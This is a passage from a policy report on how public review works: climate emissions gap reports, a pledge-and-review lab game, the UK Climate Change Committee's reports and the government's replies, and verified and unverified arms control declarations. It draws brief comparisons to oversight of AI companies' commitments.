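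The new path starts in 2025. It lets warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before falling back to 1.5°C by 2100, and it relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. It allows higher emissions in 2035, so the gap between it and the pledges is smaller. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes if measured against the old path. Rogelj warned readers that the smaller gap was "NOT a sign of progress".

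UNEP had good reason to replace a path that nobody could follow. It also published the gap on the old basis, so readers can separate the effect of the new benchmark from the effect of changes in pledges.

Even estimates of past emissions get revised. The 2025 edition put emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. UNEP has since revised that estimate, and now thinks that emissions fell by about 0.1 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2025, to 58.4 billion. It considers even the direction of the change unclear, because the uncertainty is 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Comparing the new figure for 2025 with the old one for 2024 would show a rise of 0.7 billion tonnes, so figures for both years should come from the same edition.

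Changes in method can also make governments look better. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered its estimate of warming under full implementation of the pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. Updated methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

UNEP has published 17 of these reports, and the gap remains large. Climate Action Tracker considers that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. The reports may still have had some influence, because emissions might have been higher without them. UNEP also finds that climate policies have reduced emissions and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, though falling prices, rather than the reports, could explain that growth.

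The headline gap is collective, so any government can blame the others for it. UNEP also examines large emitters separately, and Climate Action Tracker rates individual countries, but neither can require a reply. (The UK's Climate Change Committee, by contrast, addresses its reports to one government, which must answer them by law.)

### Testing pledges and reviews with poker chips

Researchers cannot observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) simulated climate negotiations on a small scale in a laboratory in Magdeburg, Germany. They divided 195 students into 39 groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep chips or contribute them to the group. The instructions did not mention climate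 change.

Every contributed chip, of either colour, paid €0.05 to each of the five players. The group also faced a possible catastrophe that would cost each player €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, each extra chip lowered the chance by two percentage points, so a group that contributed 70 chips faced a 60% chance:

(100 − 70) ÷ 50 = 0.6

The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up some of the expensive red ones. Once contributions passed 50 chips, another red chip saved each player an average of €0.40 by lowering the risk (2% of €20), on top of the usual €0.05 return. The player who contributed it paid €1 and got back €0.45, while the group gained €2.25. Each player would leave with €24 if everyone contributed everything, but with €14.50 if everyone followed their own interest.

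The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual contributions and made the actual contributions in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see all the figures. In some groups, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools. The grades did not affect the money, but the whole group could see each player's average grade.

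Barrett and Dannenberg compared three moments for this review with groups that had no review at all.

| When the players graded each other | Targets | Pledges | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the pledges | Higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Between the two stages of contributing | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |
| After all the contributions | Higher | Higher | 19% higher, but uncertain |

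The evidence for higher pledges is statistically weak, and most differences were small. The 19% rise has a P value of 0.112, which means that if the review had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. Each of the two conditions had only ten groups, and contributions in the reviewed groups ranged from 25 chips to 95, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect or exaggerated one.

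If the effect is real, it is valuable, since after-the-fact review cut the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. But groups with such a review were still more likely than not to suffer the catastrophe.

The players who received their grades at the end could no longer change their contributions, so only the expectation of being graded could have influenced them. A similar expectation may have influenced the Dutch and British head teachers who felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Barrett and Dannenberg found that the review worked indirectly, by leading players to propose higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Players who pledged more tended to contribute more, and high pledges also made others expect more from the group.

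Players who pledged little usually contributed little, however, while those who pledged a lot sometimes contributed a lot and sometimes very little. In the final review, players who had pledged more received worse grades for the same contribution, apparently because the others could see who had fallen short. Players also graded themselves more favourably than the others graded them, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

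The game differs from climate policy in ways that could make reviews look either weaker or stronger than they are. The students played the real game only once, so nobody had to face the same group again after a bad grade. Governments return every two years, and ministers care more about their reputations than anonymous students do. But the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while governments mostly report their own emissions. Ministers also have voters and domestic industries who may object to the cost.

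Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should start developing other kinds of agreement alongside the Paris system. The experiment partly supports this, since none of the reviews brought the average group close to safety, but it did not test any of the alternatives.

### Which governments respond to shame

Reviews could have more influence if voters learn about them and punish their own government for breaking a promise. Tingley and Tomz, in *What a Shame?*, tested whether foreign criticism turns public opinion against a government that does so. In September and October 2018, they asked 5,785 American adults to imagine that the United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. They randomly assigned participants to read that the government then passed laws that cut emissions by 25%, passed laws that cut them by 5%, or did nothing.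 Half the participants also read that many countries thought the United States should be ashamed of itself.

Without this criticism, people liked the 5% cut, which broke the pledge, almost as much as the 25% cut. The criticism made the 5% cut much less popular among Democrats, Republicans and independents. It had no effect on approval of the 25% cut or of doing nothing, which was already unpopular. Praise from other countries did not make the 25% cut more popular.

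The result suggests that criticism is most useful when a government has done something that looks respectable but falls well short of what it promised. People can recognise inaction on their own, but they may need an outsider to tell them that a new law delivers only a fifth of what the government pledged. A weak AI safety framework could mislead readers similarly.

Governments can also reduce the effect by responding. Telling other countries not to meddle won back some Republicans and independents for the imaginary government but made little difference overall. Admitting fault and promising to do more worked better, though neither response persuaded Democrats. A duty to respond is therefore risky, because a well-written apology may restore some of a government's popularity before the government has changed anything.

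The participants were reacting to an invented story, and approval in a survey does not necessarily change policy. For example, doing nothing was unpopular in the experiment even among Republicans, yet a Republican president later took the United States out of the Agreement.

Astrid Dannenberg also led a 2023 survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% supported using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect climate policy in their own country. Those who expected the most from naming and shaming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, high public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges.

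Europe fits this description best. The researchers expected shame to work less well in the United States, and least in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. So shame seems to have the most influence on governments that already want to act. It may still be useful for them, because even committed governments can slip when circumstances change. When Russia cut its gas supplies, for example, European governments had reasons to burn more coal for longer, but they kept emissions in line with their earlier goals. Dannenberg's team thought international visibility and domestic pressure plausibly helped, but high energy prices and binding European climate laws could also explain much of the result.

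The survey measured what experts expected to happen, and people who have worked for years on a treaty may overestimate its influence. It is still better evidence than a poll of the general public, because the respondents know how their own governments make decisions. The survey and the laboratory game give modest support for comparing countries publicly, but neither measured whether emissions fell.

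The experts wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. Emily Carlton, one of Dannenberg's co-authors, pointed out that such bodies are bad at it because they need governments' cooperation, and that campaign groups and the media are more effective. UNEP can calculate that a pledge is too weak, and a newspaper or campaign group can then use that calculation to criticise the government that made the pledge.

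## The UK Climate Change Committee: a government that must answer

The Climate Change Committee is an independent public body that advises the British government on cutting emissions. Every summer it reports to Parliament on the country's progress, and by law the government must publish a reply in the autumn. In June 2026 the committee found that the government had credible plans for only 44% of the cuts needed to meet its 2030 climate pledge.

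The government must respond to the committee's recommendations but does not have to accept them. It has carried out some, given vague replies to others and rejected limiting demand for flights. The High Court has twice found the government's climate plans unlawful, although the committee's ratings were not decisive in either case.

### What the law requires

The *Climate Change Act 2008* set a legal target of cutting emissions to at least 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. A minister can change the percentage by order, but only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy.

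Since few of today's ministers will be in office in 2050, the Act also requires carbon budgets, legal limits on the country's total emissions over five years. The government sets each one about 12 years ahead. It must prepare policies to meet them, as the environmental law charity ClientEarth explains in *What is the Climate Change Act*.

Two deadlines then recur every year:

- **By 30 June,** the committee must report to Parliament on the progress made, the progress still needed, and whether the country is likely to meet its carbon budgets and the 2050 target. (In some years it has until 15 July.)
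- **By 15 October,** the government must give Parliament a response to "the points raised" in the report.

The committee must judge whether targets are "likely to be met", so it has to look ahead and assess whether the government's policies are adequate. The Paris Agreement's reviewers are not allowed to assess adequacy.

The Act requires the government to respond, but not to accept a recommendation, explain a refusal or set a date for action. Ministers can also extend either deadline by order, though Parliament can cancel the order. The government's reply to the 2025 report is dated 29 October, two weeks after the usual deadline.

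### Rating plans before the results arrive

Judged only by its carbon budgets, the UK is doing well. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) records that the country met its first three budgets and is very likely to meet the fourth, which covers 2023 to 2027. That budget allows 1,950 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, and the country used 1,124 million in the first three years. This leaves an average of 413 million for each of the last two:

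(1,950 − 1,124) ÷ 2 = 413

Emissions counted towards the budget had already fallen to 367 million tonnes in 2025. But the government set this budget before the UK adopted its net-zero target, so meeting it would not put the country on course for net zero. The committee therefore also measures progress against the UK's Paris Agreement pledge to cut emissions by at least 68% between 1990 and 2030.

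Nobody can yet know whether the government will keep that pledge, so the committee rates how likely the government's policies are to deliver the cuts expected of them.

| Rating | What it means | Share of the cuts needed for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible plans | Funding, timelines and other necessary conditions are in place | 44% |
| Some risks | Plans may need adjusting | 15% |
| Significant risks | Plans are still under development or need further work | 19% |
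| Insufficient plans | Plans are missing, clearly inadequate or unfunded | 4% |
| Outside the government's plan | No policy even aims to deliver these cuts | 17% |

The last row shows that the government would miss its 2030 pledge even if every policy worked. The government says it is committed to the target, but its own plan, published in October 2025, falls short of it. The committee could point this out more than four years before the target date, while ministers still had time to add policies.

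Changes in the ratings are harder to interpret. *Accelerating to net zero*, the UK government's reply to the 2024 report, noted that credible plans had covered just a third of the required cuts. The rise to 44% is not clear evidence of progress, because the committee now uses a different plan and baseline and warns against comparing its 2026 percentages with the previous year's. Its estimates in tonnes allow a fairer comparison. If only the policies in the top two categories succeed, emissions in 2030 would be 356 million tonnes, about 11 million lower than the committee estimated a year earlier but still 64 million above the level the pledge requires.

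The 2024 reply also shows how a change of government can affect the way a report is received. Labour had taken office two weeks before the committee published its findings, and it readily quoted them to describe what it had inherited. Two years later the committee found that Labour's plan would cut emissions from road transport and buildings more slowly than the previous government's plan.

### Indicators that give early warning

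The committee also tracks what people are buying and building, to judge whether a policy is working. These figures can reveal a problem well before it affects national emissions.

| Indicator | Result in 2025 | What the government's plans or targets require |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Nearly a quarter of new sales | Sales are keeping pace |
| Electric vans | 9.5% of new sales | More than this; sales are off track |
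| Heat pumps fitted in existing homes | About 52,000 | About 250,000 a year by 2030 |
| New onshore wind capacity | 0.3 gigawatts | 2.1 to 2.5 gigawatts a year until 2030 |
| New solar capacity | 2.8 gigawatts | About 5 gigawatts a year until 2030 |

Heat pumps, which warm homes with electricity instead of gas, show why this is useful. Too few homes have one for them to have much effect on emissions yet, so a slowdown in installations would hardly show up in the national total. To rise from 52,000 in 2025 to 250,000 in 2030, installations would have to grow by about 37% a year:

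52,000 × 1.37⁵ ≈ 250,000

Heat pump installations grew by 56% in 2024 but only 7% in 2025. The committee traced the slowdown to fewer installations under a scheme for low-income households, which the government has since closed. The committee could then recommend that the government fill that gap.

A monitoring report on AI companies could use similar indicators. For example, a company that has promised to test its next model for dangerous abilities should already be hiring testers and arranging outside access. An assessor who found no sign of either could warn of the problem before the model's release.

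### One recommendation and its replies

The committee numbers each recommendation, which makes it easier to follow from year to year. In R2025-046, the committee asks the government to make electricity cheaper by removing levies and other policy costs from bills. It had also made cheaper electricity a priority in 2024.

The request matters because a heat pump produces about three units of heat from each unit of electricity. If electricity costs much more than three times as much as gas, many households would pay more to run a heat pump than a boiler. In the UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025), ministers agreed that the difference in price "needs to be addressed". They promised that lower bills would be "core to every decision we make" and said they would set out their plans "in due course".

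A few weeks later, the government removed some of the policy costs in its November Budget. The committee welcomed this in 2026 but judged it insufficient, and repeated the recommendation under the same number. It calculated that removing the rest would lower the price of electricity to 3.1 times that of gas. A typical household with a £7,500 grant and a standard tariff would need the ratio to fall to 2.9 to break even on a heat pump.

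The committee may have helped bring about the change in November, but voters' anger about energy bills gave the government another strong reason to act. The price ratio is also a poor measure of what the government achieved. It rose from 3.9 in spring 2025 to 4.7 in early 2026, partly because gas became cheaper, then fell to 4.3 that spring, partly because of the Budget. In May the committee expected it to fall to 3.6 over the summer, after the war in Iran had raised the price of gas, so ministers could not take credit for the whole drop from 4.7.

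Other recommendations had different outcomes:

- **New homes.** The committee wanted rules to keep new homes off the gas grid. The government pointed to its planned building standard, and in March 2026 it announced regulations requiring low-carbon heating in new buildings in England and Wales. The recommendation does not appear on the 2026 list for the UK government.
- **Public buildings.** The committee asked for a comprehensive programme to decarbonise them. In its main answer, the government cited solar panels for about 250 schools and 260 health service sites, and noted that existing grants would run until 2027/28. By 2026 it had announced the closure of the grant scheme without a replacement, and the committee asked again.
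- **Flying.** The committee wants backup measures, including limits on demand for flights, in case cleaner fuels arrive too slowly. The government replied that aviation could reach net zero "without the need to limit demand". The committee made the recommendation again in 2026.

The reply on flying is a refusal, but it is the most useful of the three to readers because it sets out a disagreement that MPs can debate and later evidence can settle. The reply on public buildings describes real spending, but the solar panels it cites do not replace gas boilers. The government's document prints each recommendation beside its answer, so readers can spot such mismatches.

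The 2026 report makes 47 priority recommendations to the UK government, and 29 of them have reference numbers from 2025. Some of the 29 will take years to carry out, so a repeated number does not necessarily mean that the government ignored the recommendation. At least one recommendation with a new number, about public buildings, is also a repeat. A short status line for each item, such as "done", "partly done" or "refused", would save readers from comparing the lists.

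The committee has also stopped making clear who should act on its main recommendations. Some earlier reports, including the one in 2023, named the department responsible for each, but the 2026 report lists them by sector, such as buildings or aviation. Many sectors involve several departments. For instance, the Treasury controls taxes on electricity while the energy department runs heat pump grants, so each can leave action to the other.

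The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK's clean electrification roadmap* (2026), published on 12 November, addressed the main subject of that year's report, the switch from fossil fuels to electricity. It describes measures the government has already passed, funded or begun. The roadmap is not the response required by the Act, and the department could choose which subjects to include. A reply organised around the committee's recommendations gives the department much less freedom to skip the difficult ones.

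### How Parliament uses the reports

The Climate Change Committee cannot punish ministers, but it gives MPs material for questioning them. For a hearing on 9 September 2026, the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) listed likely topics that closely matched those in the June report, including electric cars, heat pumps and demand for flights. The witnesses came from the Climate Change Committee, so before the government's reply was due, MPs could ask how it had reached its conclusions.

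*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined references to the committee in parliamentary debates and found that politicians from different parties treated it as a trusted source of information. Many used its analysis to argue for more ambitious policy. This is good evidence that the reports reach people who can question the government. It does not show how often their questions changed policy, and politicians who already wanted faster emissions cuts had reason to quote a body that agreed with them.

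MPs can also ask ministers for information, but without a legal deadline for replies they may wait a long time. Esterson (2026), who chairs the House of Commons energy committee, wrote to the energy secretary before the summer break about cuts to the department's capital budget. On 30 October he was still asking for a detailed account, and he mentioned press speculation that the cuts would affect the Warm Homes Plan, which pays for insulation and heat pumps. In June the Climate Change Committee had counted the publication of that plan as progress, an assessment that could become outdated within months if the plan lost its funding.

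### Two defeats in court

Carbon budgets are legal obligations, so campaigners can go to court if they think the government has no lawful plan for meeting them. ClientEarth, Friends of the Earth and the Good Law Project did so twice.

In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. But they had not told the minister who approved the strategy about the 5% shortfall or about each policy's expected contribution. The strategy did not give Parliament this information either. The court ordered the government to produce a new report.

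The government published a replacement plan in March 2023, and the High Court ruled it unlawful too in May 2024. The energy secretary had approved the plan assuming that every policy would deliver its expected emissions cuts in full. His officials' evidence did not support this assumption, and they had not told him enough about the risks to individual policies.

The committee's most important contribution was to recommend, before either case began, the level of the sixth carbon budget. The government accepted that level and Parliament made it law, so the court had a definite number against which to compare the plans. Campaigners also used the committee's low ratings to argue in public that the plans were weak. But the judges based their decisions on what ministers knew when they approved the plans, and did not decide whether the committee had rated the policies correctly.

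The second ruling nonetheless supports the committee's approach. The court objected to a plan that assumed its policies would be delivered in full, and the committee's ratings are meant to test that assumption. An official who has read the ratings cannot easily tell a minister that no policy is at risk.

The rulings forced the government to rewrite its plans, but the court did not order any particular cut in emissions. The government published its latest plan on 29 October 2025, about four years after the original strategy. The committee then rated it and found the gap for 2030. Litigation therefore gave the committee a better document to examine, but only after a long delay. An AI company that misses a voluntary commitment usually faces no comparable lawsuit, because no statute requires it to have a plan sufficient to meet that commitment.

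### Why emissions fell

British emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level, but the committee's reports don't account for all of this reduction. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity supply, as power companies replaced coal and gas with renewables. Government subsidies and the falling cost of wind and solar power around the world both contributed a great deal.

Some of the recent reductions had little to do with the committee's advice. Emissions fell by 7.3 million tonnes in 2025. Industry cut 5.4 million, largely because the Port Talbot steelworks in Wales had closed its blast furnaces the year before. The government is helping to pay for an electric furnace there, so climate policy played some part. Emissions from heating buildings also fell despite a colder winter, and the committee thinks high energy prices may have led people to use less.

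Researchers could test the committee's judgment by comparing its old ratings with what happened later. If policies it rated as credible usually delivered their emissions cuts, and those it rated as having significant risks usually did not, its judgments would deserve more weight. This would still not show that the ratings had caused ministers to improve anything.

### Independence under political pressure

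The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the committee's members and fund its work, so they can weaken it without changing the law. After its chair, Lord Deben, left in 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years. It continued to criticise the government throughout, but a government that disliked its findings could leave posts empty for longer, choose more sympathetic members or cut its budget.

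Until recently, broad political support was the Climate Change Act's main protection. Almost every MP backed the Act in 2008, and a Conservative government introduced the net-zero target in 2019. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Reform UK also opposes the net-zero target.

The House of Commons energy committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus on climate had broken down. It attributed this to a surge in gas prices and the cost of living, and argued that people had wrongly blamed the move to clean energy for a crisis caused by fossil fuels. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs. Opponents of the Act would give different causes, arguing that legal targets push up energy bills and let unelected advisers and judges constrain elected ministers.

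The last objection is partly right, since the Act limits what ministers can do without going back to Parliament. But ministers can reject the committee's advice, Parliament votes on each carbon budget, and a majority of MPs can change or repeal the Act, including the government's duty to answer the committee. In 2026 the government accepted the committee's main advice on the seventh budget, which requires a cut in emissions of about 87% by 2038 to 2042, and Parliament approved the budget, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026).

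## Arms control: declarations with and without inspection

Arms control treaties often require governments to declare their weapons, or facilities that could make them, to rivals who have reason to doubt the declarations. Nobody verifies the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, while international inspectors check those made under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia inspected each other under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.

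Inspectors can expose a false declaration, but they cannot force a government to correct it. Chemical weapons inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for more than a decade, and Syria revealed much of what was missing only after its government fell. Inspectors could count AI chips and find large data centres in similar ways, but many of the promises AI companies have made are about things much harder to count.

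| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments declare | Relevant laboratories, programmes and vaccine plants | Weapons, weapons plants and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals | Missiles, bombers, launchers and deployed warheads |
| How often | Every year | On joining, with later corrections; every year for industry | Twice a year, plus several notices a day |
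| Who sees the details | Other members, and the public if the government agrees | Inspectors and other members, under confidentiality rules | The other government |
| Who checks | Nobody | International inspectors | The other government's inspectors |
| Participation | Low, but rising for about a decade | 193 members, with four countries outside | Both countries until 2023 |
| If a declaration is false or missing | No set consequence | Questions, requests for corrections, possible loss of rights | Talks in a joint commission; the other side can stop cooperating |

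### Biological weapons: yearly forms that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as a United Nations paper records. They report on high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes and vaccine production, among other subjects. The members last updated the reporting forms in 2011, according to CBW Events, which covers the treaty's meetings.

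Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), declarations for the previous calendar year are due by 15 April. A government that misses the date faces no fixed penalty. The treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, tells governments in *How to submit* that filing late is much better than not filing at all. According to the unit's *CBM statistics*, the public can read a declaration only if the government that filed it consents.

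CBW Events reported in 2025 that the share of members filing declarations had risen steadily for about a decade. But *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, still listed low participation among the system's weaknesses, as well as doubts about the completeness and accuracy of declarations, restricted access and a lack of analysis. So even an honest and detailed declaration may have few readers. The companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire have the same problem.

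A false declaration can go unnoticed for years. The Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme when the declarations began. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Unverified declarations still have some value because they commit a government to one version of the facts. If a defector or a satellite image later reveals a laboratory that the government should have declared, other governments can show that its declaration was false, as well as ask what the laboratory was for. A government that has never filed a declaration avoids this risk, which is a reason to treat missing declarations as seriously as inaccurate ones.

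Inspection is difficult in biology because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small sample of bacteria can quickly grow into a large stock. Members nevertheless returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

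### Chemical weapons: inspectors with limited powers

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A country that joins must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy both under the inspectors' supervision. Members also declare ordinary chemical plants that handle certain industrial chemicals that can be used to make weapons.

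According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), inspectors were on track to complete 200 industrial inspections that year and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, but they could not verify the destruction of stockpiles that members had hidden.

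The inspectors' powers have other gaps. Governments must declare the tear gas and similar agents they keep for policing, but do not have to accept regular inspections of these stocks. The treaty bans using these agents in war, and laboratories chosen by the OPCW found one of them, CS, in grenades and soil that Ukraine had collected near the front line. The inspectorate also cannot open an investigation on its own initiative. When allegations of chemical attacks emerged in Sudan, it had to leave the matter to member governments, and Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan for an explanation.

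Inspections also depend on members paying their contributions. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a letter in which arms control experts told the US secretary of state that the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for 2026, about a fifth of the OPCW's annual budget. Its financial advisers had warned in July that it might have to start cancelling or postponing inspections by mid-August. A member could therefore weaken the inspections without breaking any of the treaty's rules on weapons.

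### How inspectors tested Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It submitted its initial declaration on 23 October, according to the OPCW (2023). The document was more than 700 pages long, the NZ Herald reported. An American spokeswoman declined to discuss its contents because of the OPCW's rules.

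Syria's disarmament went well when measured against its declaration. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. But the inspectors also had to find out whether Syria had declared everything.

The OPCW set up a special team in April 2014 to check Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team visited Syria 25 times, held more than 70 interviews with people involved in the weapons programme and collected more than 160 samples. It compared what it found with the declaration. Traces of an undeclared nerve agent, for example, meant that either the declaration was incomplete or Syria had to explain the traces.

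Syria had first declared four chemical warfare agents and later added a fifth. Almost three years after the checks began, the inspectors had detected four more that it had not adequately explained, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Under questioning, Syria eventually declared or acknowledged:

- one more production facility and four more research facilities
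- research on five more chemical warfare agents
- several thousand more munitions
- significant additional amounts of chemical agents

Some corrections were hard to check. In 2014 Syria declared a facility that had made the poison ricin, but maintained that it had disposed of all the ricin before joining the treaty. The Washington Examiner's *OPCW document* reported that the facility was in an area outside government control. Inspectors therefore could not easily visit it.

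The Assad government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member governments, gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote. The suspension had little visible effect on the declaration.

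After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites they had not seen before. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors had information about more than 100 others that might be relevant. They had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. They had also just found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents.

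Syria corrected its declaration in June, almost 13 years after the original. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Syria added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The search continues. According to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by Syria's state news agency, a team identified what it believed to be more equipment from the programme in early November.

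The discoveries of May 2026 confirmed the inspectors' long-standing suspicion that weapons were missing from the declaration. They make it hard to accept the accusation by Russia, an ally of the Assad government, that the OPCW was dragging out the process for political reasons. Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW could have settled the matter much earlier if it had acted in good faith.

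The inspectors were much better at detecting the deception than at ending it. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* argued that the new government cooperated because it wanted sanctions relief and better relations abroad, "not because outside enforcement finally worked". The inspectors' earlier work helped by giving the new government and its foreign supporters a list of questions to start from, but Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons while the inspectors were asking those questions.

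The members also relaxed their terms for restoring Syria's rights. In 2021 they had required Syria to complete every measure in the 90-day demand. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council take partial progress into account, and the council restored the rights in July 2026 with issues unresolved. This was a reasonable way to reward a government that had inherited the weapons, but it did not show that the declaration was complete.

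### New START: rivals count each other's warheads

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

The two governments exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes, such as taking a missile out of service. These notices averaged five or six a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a research organisation in Moscow. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year. In ten years they carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notices, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*.

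The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors checked warhead numbers under the treaty. Each government gave the other a list of how many warheads were on each of its missiles. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Checking a few missiles can deter cheating on many. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors choose ten missiles at random over a year. Their chance of finding at least one violation is:

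1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

After two years it is 88%. The method works only because each missile has its own declared warhead count. If Russia had declared only a national total, an inspector who counted four warheads on one missile could not have told whether the total was wrong.

The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Russian state news agency TASS attributes the decision to American demands to inspect Russian sites when Russia could not inspect American ones. The Russian International Affairs Council instead emphasises that Russia had to tell the United States where its heavy bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. Disclosures that are reassuring in peacetime can help an enemy choose targets during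 a war.

Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but the United States found it harder to confirm that it did. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the State Department's January 2025 conclusion that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The department was highly confident that there had been no large violation, but American intelligence could evidently no longer compare Russia's figures with counts of individual missiles.

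New START relied on each side's wish to keep inspecting the other. If one side cheated or withheld data, the other could raise it in a joint commission or stop cooperating too. The threat to stop cooperating no longer deterred Russia once it decided it would rather have no inspections by either side. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits or inspections, as RFE/RL reported.

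### Confidential details and public totals

The OPCW's deputy head explained in the *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that inspectors need enough information to confirm that members are complying, while members have legitimate concerns about protecting sensitive information. A list of warheads and their locations would help an attacker, a map of nerve agent stores would help a terrorist, and a detailed description of a chemical plant could help its competitors. Many governments would refuse intrusive inspections if they had to publish the results.

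Under New START, the public mostly saw totals, which the State Department usually published twice a year. Readers could compare them with the treaty's limits and follow changes over time. Defense Daily's *Updated New START Data Shows Steady Arsenal Cuts, Russian Warhead Uptick*, for example, reported that both arsenals were generally shrinking but that Russia had increased its deployed warheads. The totals did not show where the warheads were or whether inspectors had found any discrepancies.

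People outside government could place some trust in the totals because a rival had seen the details and had good reason to object if the totals were false. The redactions in Anthropic's risk reports lack this check, since no competitor or government routinely receives the full version.

The OPCW publishes a monthly report on Syria, and the May 2026 report was the 152nd. The reports do not reproduce Syria's 700-page chemical weapons declaration, but they show how many issues inspectors have raised and resolved, which deadlines Syria has missed, and whether the inspectors consider the declaration "accurate and complete". Readers can follow the dispute without getting information that would help them make or steal chemical weapons.

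Biological declarations are in one way the most open of the three, because anyone can read the full text of those that governments agree to publish. But if a reader notices that a declaration omits a laboratory, there is no inspectorate to investigate.

### The American compliance report

Every year the US State Department publishes its own judgments on which countries are keeping arms control agreements. By law, the report is due to Congress by 15 April. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, it must describe, among other things, how the United States and other countries are meeting their obligations.

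The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) begins with the United States, then covers other countries treaty by treaty, including sections on New START and on Burma and North Korea under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The department names governments and judges them against specific obligations. The UN's AI panel has generally avoided this.

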